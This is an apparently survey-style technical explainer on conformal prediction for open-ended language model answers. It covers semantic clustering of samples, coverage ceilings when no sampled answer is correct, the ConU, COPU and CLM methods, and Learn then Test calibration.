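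A common remedy is to adjust the probability for length. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses one such formula for the probability-based methods in its experiments. The formula would turn 0.59 and 0.12 into about 0.68 and 0.41, which narrows the gap. But the adjusted numbers are no longer probabilities, and the formula is a convention that could have been different.

Length adjustment also does nothing about a second problem, which is that one meaning can have many wordings. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with these probabilities:

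| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 |
| It is Canberra | 0.20 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 |
| Sydney | 0.35 |

The most likely meaning, with a total probability of 0.65, is correct, but the most likely string is wrong. On a multiple-choice exam, one letter would get the whole 0.65. Here the best correct string has a score of 0.70, and calibration questions like this one raise the threshold for every question. The sets also repeat answers. For example, a threshold of 0.80 returns "Sydney", "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", and the last two are the same answer.

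The model's probabilities may not be available. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo review 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*. They note that closed models may provide only partial information, such as sampled answers or the probabilities of some tokens. They add that a model's probabilities are often miscalibrated, particularly after training to follow instructions or to please human raters.

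### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

The usual fix is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count meanings instead of strings. Suppose the four answers above appear 6, 4, 3 and 7 times in 20 samples. A program groups them by meaning into semantic clusters, one for Canberra with 13 answers and one for Sydney with 7. A simple nonconformity score for a cluster is one minus its share of the samples, which gives 0.35 for Canberra and 0.65 for Sydney.

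Calibration again uses the lowest score of any correct answer, here a cluster, and the set for a new prompt contains one representative of each cluster that passes. (If no sample is acceptable, there is no such score to compute, a problem that *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses.)

The clusters can be wrong. One method groups two answers if each implies the other. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses a faster method based on embedding similarity. The first answer starts a cluster, and every other answer whose similarity to it is at least 0.7 joins. The first answer left over starts the next cluster, and so on. The result can depend on the order of the samples. If answer B is close to both A and C, but A and C are not close to each other, starting from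 B gives one cluster and starting from A gives two.

If the program splits the Canberra answers into three clusters, the problem of competing wordings returns. The prediction sets get larger, but the guarantee still holds as long as the grader accepts each wording.

Merging different answers in one cluster is worse. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both Australian cities, so a program could put all 20 samples together. Azizi represents a cluster by its most frequent answer, which here would be "Sydney". To grade a cluster, Azizi compares the reference with the representative and, in the tests based on shared words, with the other members too. In those tests, the merged cluster could count as correct because it contains "Canberra", even though the user sees only "Sydney". Grading only the representatives shown to the user avoids this. Bad clustering then makes the sets less useful but doesn't make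 the coverage figure misleading.

Even perfect clusters don't show why the samples disagree. A model asked for the capital of South Africa might split its answers among three cities because all three are right or because it is guessing. Azizi tries to distinguish these causes by having the model restate each question in five ways and answer each version ten times. Disagreement between versions should indicate an ambiguous question, and disagreement within a version should indicate ignorance. But disagreement between versions only weakly predicted which questions people had labelled ambiguous. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one, was between 0.53 and 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5.

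### Counting answers in "API Is Enough"

Su and colleagues developed a method for models that reveal only their answers. It counts identical strings, ignoring differences such as capitalization and punctuation, and doesn't group answers by meaning. Their prompts also reduce variation in wording by starting with 32 sample questions that have very short answers.

An answer's probability can be estimated from how often it appears in the model's samples. Su and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 9,604 samples per prompt. This figure uses the normal approximation and assumes the worst case, a probability of one half: (1.96 / (2 × 0.01))² = 98² = 9,604.

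Conformal prediction doesn't need estimates that precise, because the threshold depends only on how the scores rank. In a check on 2,000 trivia questions with 20 samples each, answers that appeared more often also had higher average probabilities. Su and colleagues therefore sample each prompt at most a few dozen times.

Small samples produce many ties, however. With 20 samples, a frequency can take only 20 values above zero, and a threshold that admits one answer admits every other answer with the same frequency. The sets become larger than necessary. To break the ties, Su and colleagues add two terms:

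score = −frequency + λ₁ × entropy − λ₂ × similarity

Entropy measures how widely the samples for a prompt are spread over different answers. It is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it breaks ties between prompts. Similarity uses word vectors to compare an answer with the most frequent answer to the same prompt, and breaks ties within a prompt. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are chosen on separate validation questions. If a calibration prompt's reference answer is not among the samples, its score is infinite.

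The similarity term assumes that the most frequent string is a good guide. In the Canberra example it would favour answers that resemble "Sydney".

The table shows the average number of answers per set for the open model Llama-2-13B. The middle columns give results for a standard conformal method based on string probability and for the method of Quach and colleagues, which calibrates when to stop sampling. All three methods came within about two percentage points of their coverage targets.

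| Dataset | Allowed error | String probability | Quach and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.19 |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 4.61 | 4.54 | 5.33 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

Counting strings worked about as well as reading the probabilities, and usually slightly better, except at the strictest target on WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The allowed error rates were also high. Su and colleagues chose them separately for each model and dataset because the models differ in how much coverage they can reach. For the weaker Vicuna-7B on WebQuestions, the lowest allowed error rate was 57.5%.

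Ashby and colleagues found that, across the literature, methods without access to probabilities had lower coverage errors and smaller sets on average than methods with access, most clearly in open-ended generation. They had expected the opposite, since methods without access work with less information. The studies differ in models, datasets and targets, so the averages don't isolate the effect of the score, but they suggest that hidden probabilities are a smaller obstacle than they seem.

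### Valid sets can be useless

A poor score leaves the guarantee intact, as it does on a multiple-choice exam, but in free text the prediction sets can be useless. Suppose the nonconformity score is the number of characters in the answer and calibration gives a threshold of 40. The prediction set for every prompt is then "any text of up to 40 characters". This set is easy to describe and contains the reference answer at least 90% of the time, but it also contains about 10⁵⁷ strings of letters and spaces.

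Campos and colleagues call a method valid if it reaches its coverage target. They call it efficient if its sets are small, and smaller for easy cases than for hard ones. In one of Su and colleagues' tests, with an allowed error of 20%, scoring by frequency alone gave sets of nearly 6.5 answers, and the full score reduced this to 4.27.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about what a good score should do. Su and colleagues' entropy term makes it harder for an answer to enter the set when the samples disagree, whereas Azizi loosens the threshold on such prompts, so that uncertain questions get larger sets. Conformal prediction permits both approaches. Azizi's sets averaged about 2.21 clusters whether the threshold accounted for both kinds of disagreement or only the kind meant to indicate ambiguity, so the refinement made little practical difference.

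The score has to be fixed before calibration. If a researcher tries many scores on the calibration questions and keeps the one with the smallest sets, those sets may be small partly by luck, and coverage on new questions can fall short. Azizi tunes the score on one group of questions and computes the final threshold on another. Su and colleagues first compute a threshold for each pair of weights, then choose the pair on validation questions. Their procedure is less strict, but the effect on coverage is probably small with thousands of calibration questions.

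### Prediction sets for the next token

The method can list every possible next token, though not every possible answer. The vocabulary is fixed, the model gives each token in it a probability, and any existing text supplies the correct next token. Predicting the next token is therefore a classification problem, and ordinary conformal prediction applies to it.

It also resembles nucleus sampling, a common way to generate text with language models. The program ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their total probability reaches a level such as 0.9, and picks one of these at random. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) asked whether such a set contains the next token of a human text 90% of the time. They ran OPT models, an open family with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia.

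The models were overconfident, so the sets contained the true token too rarely. The problem was worst when a model seemed most certain, and it was slightly worse in larger models. Ravfogel and colleagues sorted the tokens into ten groups by the model's uncertainty and calibrated a separate threshold for each group. Text generated with these thresholds was about as good as text from ordinary nucleus sampling. One automatic measure of quality rose from 0.920 to 0.933, and another fell from 0.843 to 0.840.

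#### Tokens are not exchangeable

The tokens of a text are not exchangeable, because shuffling the words of a sentence usually ruins it. Ravfogel and colleagues give two reasons to expect reasonable results anyway. First, a theorem for sequences in which distant points are nearly independent guarantees coverage of 1 − α − η, where η depends on how quickly the dependence fades and is hard to know for language. Second, they repeated the calibration with only one token from each sentence, which removes most of the dependence, and got similar results.

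That experiment supports the guarantee for a random token in a human-written sentence. But when a model writes an answer, it continues its own text, and one unusual token can lead to contexts unlike any in the calibration set.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, compute a new threshold for each token. They store the model's internal state at every position in the calibration texts. At each step of a new text, they look up the 100 most similar states and give the closest ones the most weight. The theorem behind this method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α minus a penalty, which is a weighted average of how much each calibration example's distribution differs from the new case's. They can't compute the penalty, and the theorem assumes that the weights don't depend on the data, but theirs do.

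In translation from German and Japanese into English, with a 90% target, coverage ranged from 83% to 91% and reached the target in only one of twelve settings. The sets held 16% to 38% of the vocabulary. This was still a large improvement on the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, which in the same tests covered over 99% of tokens by returning at least 94% of the vocabulary.

On English web text, the nearest-neighbour method gave coverage of 94% to 97% with sets containing 15% to 59% of the vocabulary. Plain nucleus sampling gave coverage of 89% to 90%, close to the target, with sets containing only 5% of the vocabulary, but its coverage was much worse for some set sizes. All these figures come from giving the model the reference text before each token. Ulmer and colleagues note that coverage can't be measured when the model writes freely, because there is no correct next token to check.

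#### From tokens to answers

If the token sets did have exactly 90% coverage and misses were independent, the chance that all 20 sets for a 20-token answer contain the right token would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Whether or not misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the error rates for each token. To keep that sum at 10%, each set needs 99.5% coverage for a 20-token answer and 99.95% for a 200-token answer.

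Even then, the guarantee is only that each set contains the right token. The model still picks one token from the set and may pick a wrong one. Returning every combination brings back the original problem, because three tokens in each of 20 positions make about 3.5 billion strings. The "right" token is also just the next token of one particular reference, so if a model begins "The capital" when the reference begins "Canberra", its token doesn't match even though it has made no mistake.

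*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) presents a method with a coverage guarantee for whole sequences. The method extends a set of partial answers one token at a time and keeps every extension that passes the threshold for its length. Each calibration example is a complete question with its answer, so the examples must be exchangeable but the tokens need not be. If each step has coverage 1 − α, the final set contains the reference answer with probability at least (1 − α)ᴸ, where L is the maximum number of steps.

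They tested it on adding whole numbers, with up to five steps, and on predicting the product of a chemical reaction, with up to 50 steps.

| Task | Coverage per step | Guarantee for the sequence | Measured coverage | Average number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95% | 96% | 10.4 |
| Addition | 95% | 77% | 82% | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 78% | 81% | 47 |
| Reactions | 99% | 60% | 69% | 4.1 |

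The guarantee holds, but on the longer task, sets with only 78% coverage contained an average of 47 sequences, and many contained more than 100. Both tasks also have exactly one correct string per question. Deutschmann and colleagues consider the method less suitable for ordinary language, where questions can have several valid answers and sampling works better.

### Answers with a structure

Some answers have a structure that makes a large set easy to describe, as an interval does for numbers. For example, the label "gymnastic apparatus" can replace a set containing "balance beam", "horizontal bar" and "parallel bars". The label also covers other equipment, so the new set is larger, but it is easier to read. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2025) builds prediction sets from such general labels. The user chooses how many labels a set may have, and the program finds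 the combination that covers the fewest specific answers while reaching a calibrated share of the model's probability.

One of their tests used 262 questions whose answer is a year from 1970 to 2020. The labels are intervals of years. For the question of when the building 7 Lincoln Square was completed, the ordinary prediction set was 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. The correct answer is 1979. With a 90% target, the structured sets were:

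| Intervals allowed | Prediction set | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1979–2019 | 41 |
| 2 | 1979; 1997–2019 | 24 |
| 4 | 1979; 1997; 2007; 2015–2019 | 8 |

Using more intervals makes the set more precise but harder to understand. The user chooses how many to use, and Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at some examples first.

Structure complicates the calibration because structured sets can gain members as well as lose them when the coverage target falls, while ordinary prediction sets only lose them. With two intervals and an 80% target, the set for the same question is 1996–2001 and 2007–2020, which includes 1996 and 2020 even though the 90% set leaves them out. Zhang and colleagues therefore test candidate thresholds one by one, starting with the most cautious, and keep the last one before the first failure. Average coverage met the target, even though the model's top answer was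 right only about a third of the time.

Computer programs also have a structure, made of nested parts, and leaving one part blank gives a partial program that stands for every way of filling the blank. For example, a two-line program that sorts a list and then returns "[blank]" represents infinitely many complete programs. Zhang and colleagues credit this idea to Khakhar and colleagues in 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini completes a short Python program from a description and some lines of the original, and the method decides which parts of the result to leave blank. The correct label is the program stored in the dataset, so a different program that does the same job may count as a miss.

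The method can meet any coverage target, as it can with a list of exam options, because it can always return the broadest structured set, which is 1970–2020 for the year questions and a single blank for a program. For the year questions, structure made the set readable, but the set could be computed because there were only 51 possible answers and the model scored every one. An ordinary paragraph of prose usually has neither that kind of structure nor a short list of possible answers.

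## What happens when the model never produces a correct answer?

Azizi asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, which European city is home to the Museum of Bags and Purses. The model answered 50 times, naming Antwerp 36 times and Madrid 14 times. The prediction set contained both cities but not the reference answer, Amsterdam, because the model never produced it.

Most conformal methods for free text build their prediction sets from a candidate set of sampled answers. If none of the samples is correct, the prediction set cannot contain a correct answer, even with a better score or a looser threshold.

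### The coverage ceiling

Suppose a method samples K answers to a prompt and returns some of them. If the returned answers include a correct one, then so did the K candidates. This holds for every prompt, so it also holds on average:

coverage ≤ share of prompts with at least one correct candidate

Coverage can't exceed the fraction of prompts that have at least one correct candidate. If a quarter of prompts have none, the best possible coverage is 75%. A method can always reach this ceiling by returning every candidate. Changing the score, the threshold or the size of the calibration set can't raise it, because none of these affects whether a prompt has a correct candidate.

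When a model never produces a correct answer to some prompts, conformal prediction can still guarantee any coverage the user chooses, but the prediction set may have to include all possible text. With 999 calibration prompts and a target of 90%, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈1,000 × 0.9⌉ = 900. Suppose that 250 of the prompts have no correct candidate to score. The usual convention is to set their scores to infinity, which leaves only 749 finite scores. The 900th smallest score is therefore infinite, so the valid prediction set for a new prompt includes every possible text.

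An infinite threshold admits every possible answer, including a correct one, so the theorem holds. On a multiple-choice exam, the program could return that whole set by listing all four options, though this would be unhelpful. With free text, it can return only its K candidates, which contain a correct answer 75% of the time.

If the model fails on 99 of the 999 prompts, the 900th score is the largest finite one and the method works as intended, but a 100th failure makes the threshold infinite.

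Azizi gives a missing correct answer the worst finite score, 1, instead of an infinite one, but this makes little difference. Once too many calibration prompts have no correct answer among their samples, the threshold rises so high that the sets include every sampled cluster. At least 90% of new prompts still score at or below the threshold, but for some of them the model never produced a correct answer, so their sets don't contain one.

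Prompts that the model can't answer also make the prediction sets too large for prompts it can answer. Azizi's test included a question asking who directed *Touching the Void* and two other films. Of the 50 answers, 48 correctly named Kevin Macdonald, one named Andy Anderson and one named Mike Leigh. The prediction set contained all three names. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, 97.7% of the sets under Azizi's baseline method included every cluster of answers. Azizi's refinements of the score hardly changed the average set size because almost every set was already as large as it could be.

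### Why more samples may not help

The obvious remedy is to sample more answers. If each answer is correct with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct is 1 − (1 − a)ᴷ. With a = 0.3 for every prompt, six answers leave 11.8% of prompts without a correct one and seven leave 8.2%, so seven are enough for a 90% target.

Now suppose that a is 0.6 for half the prompts and 0 for the other half. A single answer is still right 30% of the time, but the share of prompts without a correct candidate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4ᴷ. That share is 50.1% after seven answers and never falls below 50%. Single-answer accuracy therefore can't show whether seven samples are enough, as in the first case, or no number is, as in this one.

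(A probability of exactly zero is a simplification. A language model gives every text some probability, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens as nucleus sampling does. But if the chance is one in a million, it takes about 700,000 samples to have an even chance of a correct answer.)

Real prompts do differ a great deal. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) finds that the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same problem is about 0.4 to 0.6 across models and benchmarks. This correlation is zero in the first example above and 0.43 in the second. At the measured correlations, 10,000 answers to one problem give about as much information about a benchmark's average accuracy as two independent answers.

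The correlation alone doesn't determine the ceiling, because it would also be high if the hard prompts had a small chance of success rather than none. In one of the same paper's tests, the model produced a correct answer for nearly nine in ten problems.

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the number of samples from eight to sixteen raised the share of problems with a correct candidate from 60.3% to 68.9% on a set of hard geometry problems. If every problem had the same chance of success, doubling the samples would have squared the share with no correct candidate, reducing it from 39.7% to 15.7%. It fell only to 31.1%.

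The extra answers also barely helped a learned rule for picking one answer from the candidates, which was right 37.9% of the time with eight samples and 38.0% with sixteen. A prediction set can return several answers instead of picking one. But a correct answer that appears once in sixteen samples looks like any other rare answer, so a threshold loose enough to admit it will also admit many wrong ones.

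Making the samples more varied may help. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty for samples that resemble each other and explains where extra variety should help. By the formula above, a small increase in *a* raises the chance of a correct candidate by K(1 − *a*)ᴷ⁻¹ times that increase. With ten samples, that factor is 10 when *a* is 0 and 0.00000001 when *a* is 0.9. Nearly all the benefit is therefore on problems the model almost never solves.

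The penalty helped more on easier problems. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, it produced a correct answer for 54% of the 61 problems that the ordinary sampler never solved. On MATH, which contains harder competition problems, the share of problems with no correct sample fell only from 46.1% to 43.5%.

A user who sees 20 wrong answers in a row can't tell whether the model needs more attempts or can't produce a correct answer. A model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

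### Refusing targets that are out of reach

One response is to estimate the highest achievable coverage first and offer only targets below it. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li and colleagues estimate a "minimum risk level", the lowest error rate that any selection from the candidate answers could achieve. They divide the number of calibration prompts with no correct candidate by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration prompts. If 250 of 999 prompts have no correct candidate, the minimum is 25.0%.

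Each candidate answer gets a reliability score that combines the model's own uncertainty, the candidate's similarity to the other candidates and the size of its cluster. As in conformal risk control, the threshold on this score must keep (misses + 1)/(n + 1) at or below α, where n is the number of calibration examples.

In their theorem, Li and colleagues claim coverage of 1 − α for any α at or above the minimum risk level, but α must exceed the estimated minimum by at least 1/(n + 1). In the example, even the loosest threshold, which keeps every candidate, leaves 250 misses, and (250 + 1)/1,000 is 25.1%, so no threshold passes the test at α = 25.0%. The difference is about 0.05 percentage points with the roughly 2,000 calibration prompts that Li and colleagues use, but it would be 5 points with 19.

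A larger problem is that the minimum achievable error rate is only an estimate. Suppose the model's actual failure rate is 10.5% and the user wants an error rate of 10%. No selection of candidates can achieve that, but in about 29% of random calibration sets of 999 prompts, the model will fail on 99 or fewer and the method will go ahead. A cautious user could replace the estimate with an upper confidence limit. For 250 failures out of 999, the exact binomial limit at 95% confidence is about 27%, so the user could ask for coverage of up to about 73%.

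Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets, using 4,000 questions from each. Three of the datasets cover trivia, science and conversations about a text, two contain medical exam questions, and one is about finance. The researchers made the medical exam questions open-ended by removing the answer options, so the candidate answers were no longer guaranteed to include a correct one. They sampled 20 answers per question and accepted an answer if a model scored its similarity to the reference at 0.7 or more. They repeated the experiment over 100 random splits.

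When the allowed error was below the minimum risk level, coverage typically missed its target because the target was higher than the model's answers allowed. When the allowed error was above that level, coverage stayed close to the target or exceeded it, as was almost certain with random splits of the data.

Drawing more samples lowered the minimum in every setting, but each additional sample helped less than the one before. A stricter similarity requirement raised the minimum, because fewer candidates then counted as correct. It also widened the gap between the ceiling and the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, which means that under a strict rule, the 20 samples often included an acceptable wording even though the top answer failed.

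The choice of reliability score had little effect on coverage but changed the size of the sets. Merging near-identical answers made the sets smaller still.

### How high the ceiling is

Azizi calls a question "matchable" if its reference answer matches at least one cluster of sampled answers. The share of matchable questions is the coverage ceiling. The main experiment used three open models and six datasets, with 50 sampled answers per question and a coverage target of 90%. The table shows the coverage on test questions.

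| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (synthetic instructions) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA (facts about people, works and places) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

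In 16 of the 18 cases, coverage equaled the ceiling, so no other threshold could have done better with the same samples. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and Ministral on AmbigInst, where the ceilings were 100% and 88.0%. Only two of the 18 cases met the 90% target. The test sets had only 60 to 150 questions, so individual figures could be off by several points, but the shortfalls are much larger than that.

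These figures depend on the rule for matching answers. Azizi's rule is lenient, so the true ceilings may be lower. Azizi used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to recheck the 4,118 cases that the rule had marked as unmatched, but not the cases it had accepted. This found 168 more matches and raised the ceilings by up to 5 points. In another check, Azizi replaced the similarity model but kept the same cut-offs. One replacement merged every answer into a single cluster and matched it to the reference every time. On paper, this gave the best result in the study, with 100% coverage and one cluster per set.

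Azizi also varied the number of answers per question from 5 to 50. In the 26 combinations of model and dataset that started with a ceiling below 90%, this raised the ceiling by 3 to 14 percentage points. Most of the gain came early. Going from 5 to 10 answers added 2.2 points on average, while going from 40 to 50 added only about 0.6. On PopQA, no model's ceiling rose above 57.2%.

A larger model helped about as much. With the same questions and number of samples, the overall ceiling was 61.1% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. The gain was 13.5 points on AmbigQA but only 1.6 on SimpleQA.

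Combining models is another option, but models tend to fail on the same questions. Azizi's three main models agreed on whether a question was matchable 81% of the time, compared with the 50% to 53% expected if their failures were unrelated. In a pilot with four base models and Phi-4 as a backup, the average ceiling was 63% for the base models and 71% for Phi-4. Pooling a base model's answers with Phi-4's raised the average ceiling to 77%. Azizi also suggests letting the model look things up, which could raise the ceiling for any conformal method.

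These models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. In a pilot with the newer Qwen3.5-35B, the ceiling on SimpleQA was 63%, though with only 30 test questions the margin of error is large. The best current models are much stronger and probably have higher ceilings on all these datasets, but published figures on ceilings are scarce because benchmark results usually count one answer per question. Single-answer accuracy puts a lower limit on the ceiling but doesn't show how many more questions the model would get right with repeated sampling.

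The design of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) could fill this gap. The paper samples eight answers to each factual question and separates facts the model gets right at least once from facts it gets right every time. It justifies using eight by showing that the share of facts answered correctly more than half the time is stable to within half a percentage point. That reasoning doesn't apply to the coverage ceiling, which can keep rising with more samples as long as the model has any chance of finding new correct answers.

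### Picking out the answerable questions

A method could limit its coverage guarantee to questions the model can answer correctly. Azizi trains a simple classifier to predict from a question's wording whether it is matchable, meaning that the model can produce a correct answer. The method then calibrates only on questions that pass this filter, and the guarantee applies only to those questions.

The filter sometimes selects questions whose correct answer is missing from the samples. Let ρ be their share of the selected questions. Azizi proves that coverage on the selected questions lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. The upper limit is the earlier ceiling applied to the selected questions. For the lower limit, at least 1 − α of the selected questions score at or below the threshold, by the ranking argument. At worst, these include all the questions with missing answers, and subtracting their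 share leaves 1 − α − ρ.

In the experiments, average coverage was 74% on the selected questions and 65% on all questions in the same tests. Coverage was higher on the selected questions because they were easier, not because the method improved coverage on any of them. Both figures leave out tests in which the classifier was too poor to use. Including those tests, with the true labels in place of the classifier's predictions, gives 83% on the selected questions, but a deployed system doesn't have the true labels.

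A separate audit shows the cost of a stricter filter:

| Minimum predicted probability | Questions selected | Selected questions with no correct candidate (ρ) | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 32.9% | 67.1% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 16.1% | 83.9% |

Even after the filter rejected four out of five questions, 90% coverage was still impossible. A question's wording gives only limited information about whether a model knows the answer. On PopQA, adding the popularity of the question's subject raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80. PopQA supplies a popularity figure with each question, but a real user's question wouldn't come with one.

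### Two earlier ways round the problem

Two earlier methods have reported coverage near or above 90% on open-ended questions, often with models no stronger than Azizi's. Both handle questions for which the model never produces a correct answer in a way that a deployed system can't.

#### Assuming that a correct answer is there

*ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scores each sampled answer by how often its meaning appears among the samples and how similar it is to the other answers. The calibration score for a prompt is the score of the sampled answer closest to the reference, provided that answer is correct. The method therefore requires at least one correct sample for every calibration prompt, and it assumes the same for every new prompt.

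Under these conditions, the proof is sound, and it guarantees that the prediction set contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time *when the samples contain one*. In the example with 999 prompts, the user would discard the 250 failures and calibrate on the other 749, so the threshold would be the score at rank ⌈750 × 0.9⌉ = 675. New prompts are not filtered, though. About 75% of them have a correct candidate, and the set keeps a correct one in about 90% of those cases, so coverage across all new prompts is about 67.5%.

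Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by appealing to exchangeability. They argue that if none of the N calibration prompts is a failure, the chance that the next one fails is at most 1/(N + 1). That would be right if the calibration prompts were an ordinary sample that happened to contain no failures. But the method requires a calibration set with no failures, and removing them from that set doesn't show how often they occur among new prompts.

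With a 90% target and ten candidates per question, reported coverage was above 90% for all seven models on all four datasets. With a 99% target, it was above 99%. For Llama-2-7B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, coverage was 100% at every target, although the model's top answer was right only 38% of the time.

Coverage can reach 100% only if every test question has a correct answer among its ten candidates. That would be surprising for a model whose first answer is usually wrong. The test set, like the calibration set, probably included only questions that met the assumption, though a lenient similarity measure could also have raised the measured coverage. Either way, the figures don't show how often a user would get a correct answer to an unfiltered question.

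#### Adding the reference answer to the candidates

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, object that the assumption that sampling will produce a correct answer may not hold in practice. They sample answers from the model and add the reference answer if it is missing, for both calibration and test questions. They then use the model's probability for each candidate to calibrate as in classification.

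With five samples per question and a 90% target, coverage was between 87% and 97% for six models on four datasets. In the museum example, COPU would add Amsterdam to Antwerp and Madrid. If Amsterdam passed the threshold, the test would count as a success. A user who asked the same question would get Antwerp, Madrid or both, because the system would not know that Amsterdam was the correct answer to add.

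Inserting the reference answer is useful when a researcher already has the answers and wants to compare how uncertain different models are, since the size of the sets is a reasonable measure of uncertainty. *COPU* presents it mainly in this way. The guarantee then means that the threshold would accept the reference answer 90% of the time if someone supplied it. The set of all texts below a threshold is similar, because it is valid but can't be listed.

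The *COPU* paper reports a test on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B in which the coverage target fell from 75% to 68% in one-point steps. COPU's coverage fell with it, from 74.5% to 68.1%. The method of Su and colleagues, which doesn't insert the reference answer, stayed between 64.0% and 64.9%, as one would expect if it had run out of correct candidates. But the calibrated stopping rule of Quach and colleagues reached 76.5% with the same model without inserting the reference, so the limit came partly from how the COPU test sampled and matched answers, not only from the model's knowledge.

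#### What the user gets

The table compares the methods in the running example, where 25% of prompts have no correct candidate and the user asks for 90% coverage. It ignores sampling error.

| Treatment of prompts with no correct candidate | What the method guarantees | Coverage without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Give them an infinite score | 90% for the set of all possible text | 75%, by returning every candidate |
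| Leave them out (ConU) | 90% of prompts that have a correct candidate | 67.5% to 75% |
| Insert the reference (COPU) | 90% when someone supplies the reference | 65% to 75% |
| Refuse the target (Li and colleagues) | 74.9% at most | About 75% |

The lower limit for COPU comes from the same subtraction as Azizi's bound. The reference answer passes the threshold for at least 90% of prompts. At worst, these include all of the 25% where the model never produced the reference, which leaves 65% where the model produced it and it passed.

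None of these methods flags the particular prompts for which the model produced no correct answer. A set containing two wrong answers, such as Antwerp and Madrid, looks much like a set containing the right answer and one mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of ConU's limitations that real use would require a way to check whether the samples include a correct answer.

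## How can the sampling procedure itself be calibrated?

Most of the methods so far draw a fixed number of answers from the model and calibrate a cutoff for choosing which to return. But twenty draws are wasteful when the model's first answer is right, and too few when only one answer in fifty is right.

Researchers can instead calibrate the settings of the sampling procedure, such as when to stop drawing answers and which ones to discard. For each candidate combination of settings, they can run the procedure on the calibration prompts and count how many of the returned sets contain a correct answer. They then keep only the combinations that succeed often enough. This never requires scoring a text that the model didn't write. The coverage ceiling remains, because the procedure can't return an answer it never drew.

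### Conformal Language Modeling

The procedure of Quach and colleagues, Conformal Language Modeling or CLM, is the one that most later researchers compare their methods with. For each prompt, it works like this:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Draw an answer from the model.
3. If the answer's estimated quality is below a quality threshold, throw it away and go back to step 2.
4. If the answer is too similar to one already in the set, according to a similarity threshold, throw it away and go back to step 2.
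5. Otherwise, add the answer to the set.
6. Compute a confidence score for the whole set. If it reaches a stopping threshold, return the set. If not, go back to step 2.

The procedure also stops when it reaches its sampling budget, which was 20 draws in the experiments. Quality is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length, and similarity is word overlap (ROUGE-L). Quach and colleagues tried three measures of the set's confidence: the number of draws so far, the quality of the best answer in the set, and the sum of all the qualities.

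Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, the minimum quality is 0.2, the maximum similarity is 0.5, and the procedure stops when the qualities in the set add up to 1. A run might look like this:

| Draw | Answer | Quality | Highest similarity | Result | Set confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney | 0.45 | none yet | added | 0.45 |
| 2 | Sydney, Australia | 0.55 | 0.67 | rejected as a duplicate | 0.45 |
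| 3 | Melbourne | 0.10 | not checked | rejected as poor | 0.45 |
| 4 | Canberra | 0.60 | 0 | added | 1.05 |

The procedure returns "Sydney" and "Canberra". With a looser similarity threshold of 0.7, it would have added "Sydney, Australia" to the set, reached a confidence of 1.00, and stopped before drawing "Canberra".

So loosening a threshold can lose the right answer. Ordinary conformal prediction has one threshold, and loosening it only adds answers. CLM has three thresholds that interact, so it needs a different way to choose them.

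### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of settings as a series of statistical tests. Their method works with any number of thresholds, whether loosening a threshold helps or hurts. For each combination of thresholds, the starting assumption is that the true miss rate is above α. The calibration prompts can then provide evidence against this assumption.

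Quach and colleagues run the procedure on n calibration prompts and count the misses, which are the sets without a correct answer. The p-value is the probability of seeing that few misses, or fewer, if the true miss rate were exactly α:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ observed misses)

The combination qualifies if p is at most δ, a failure probability that the user chooses.

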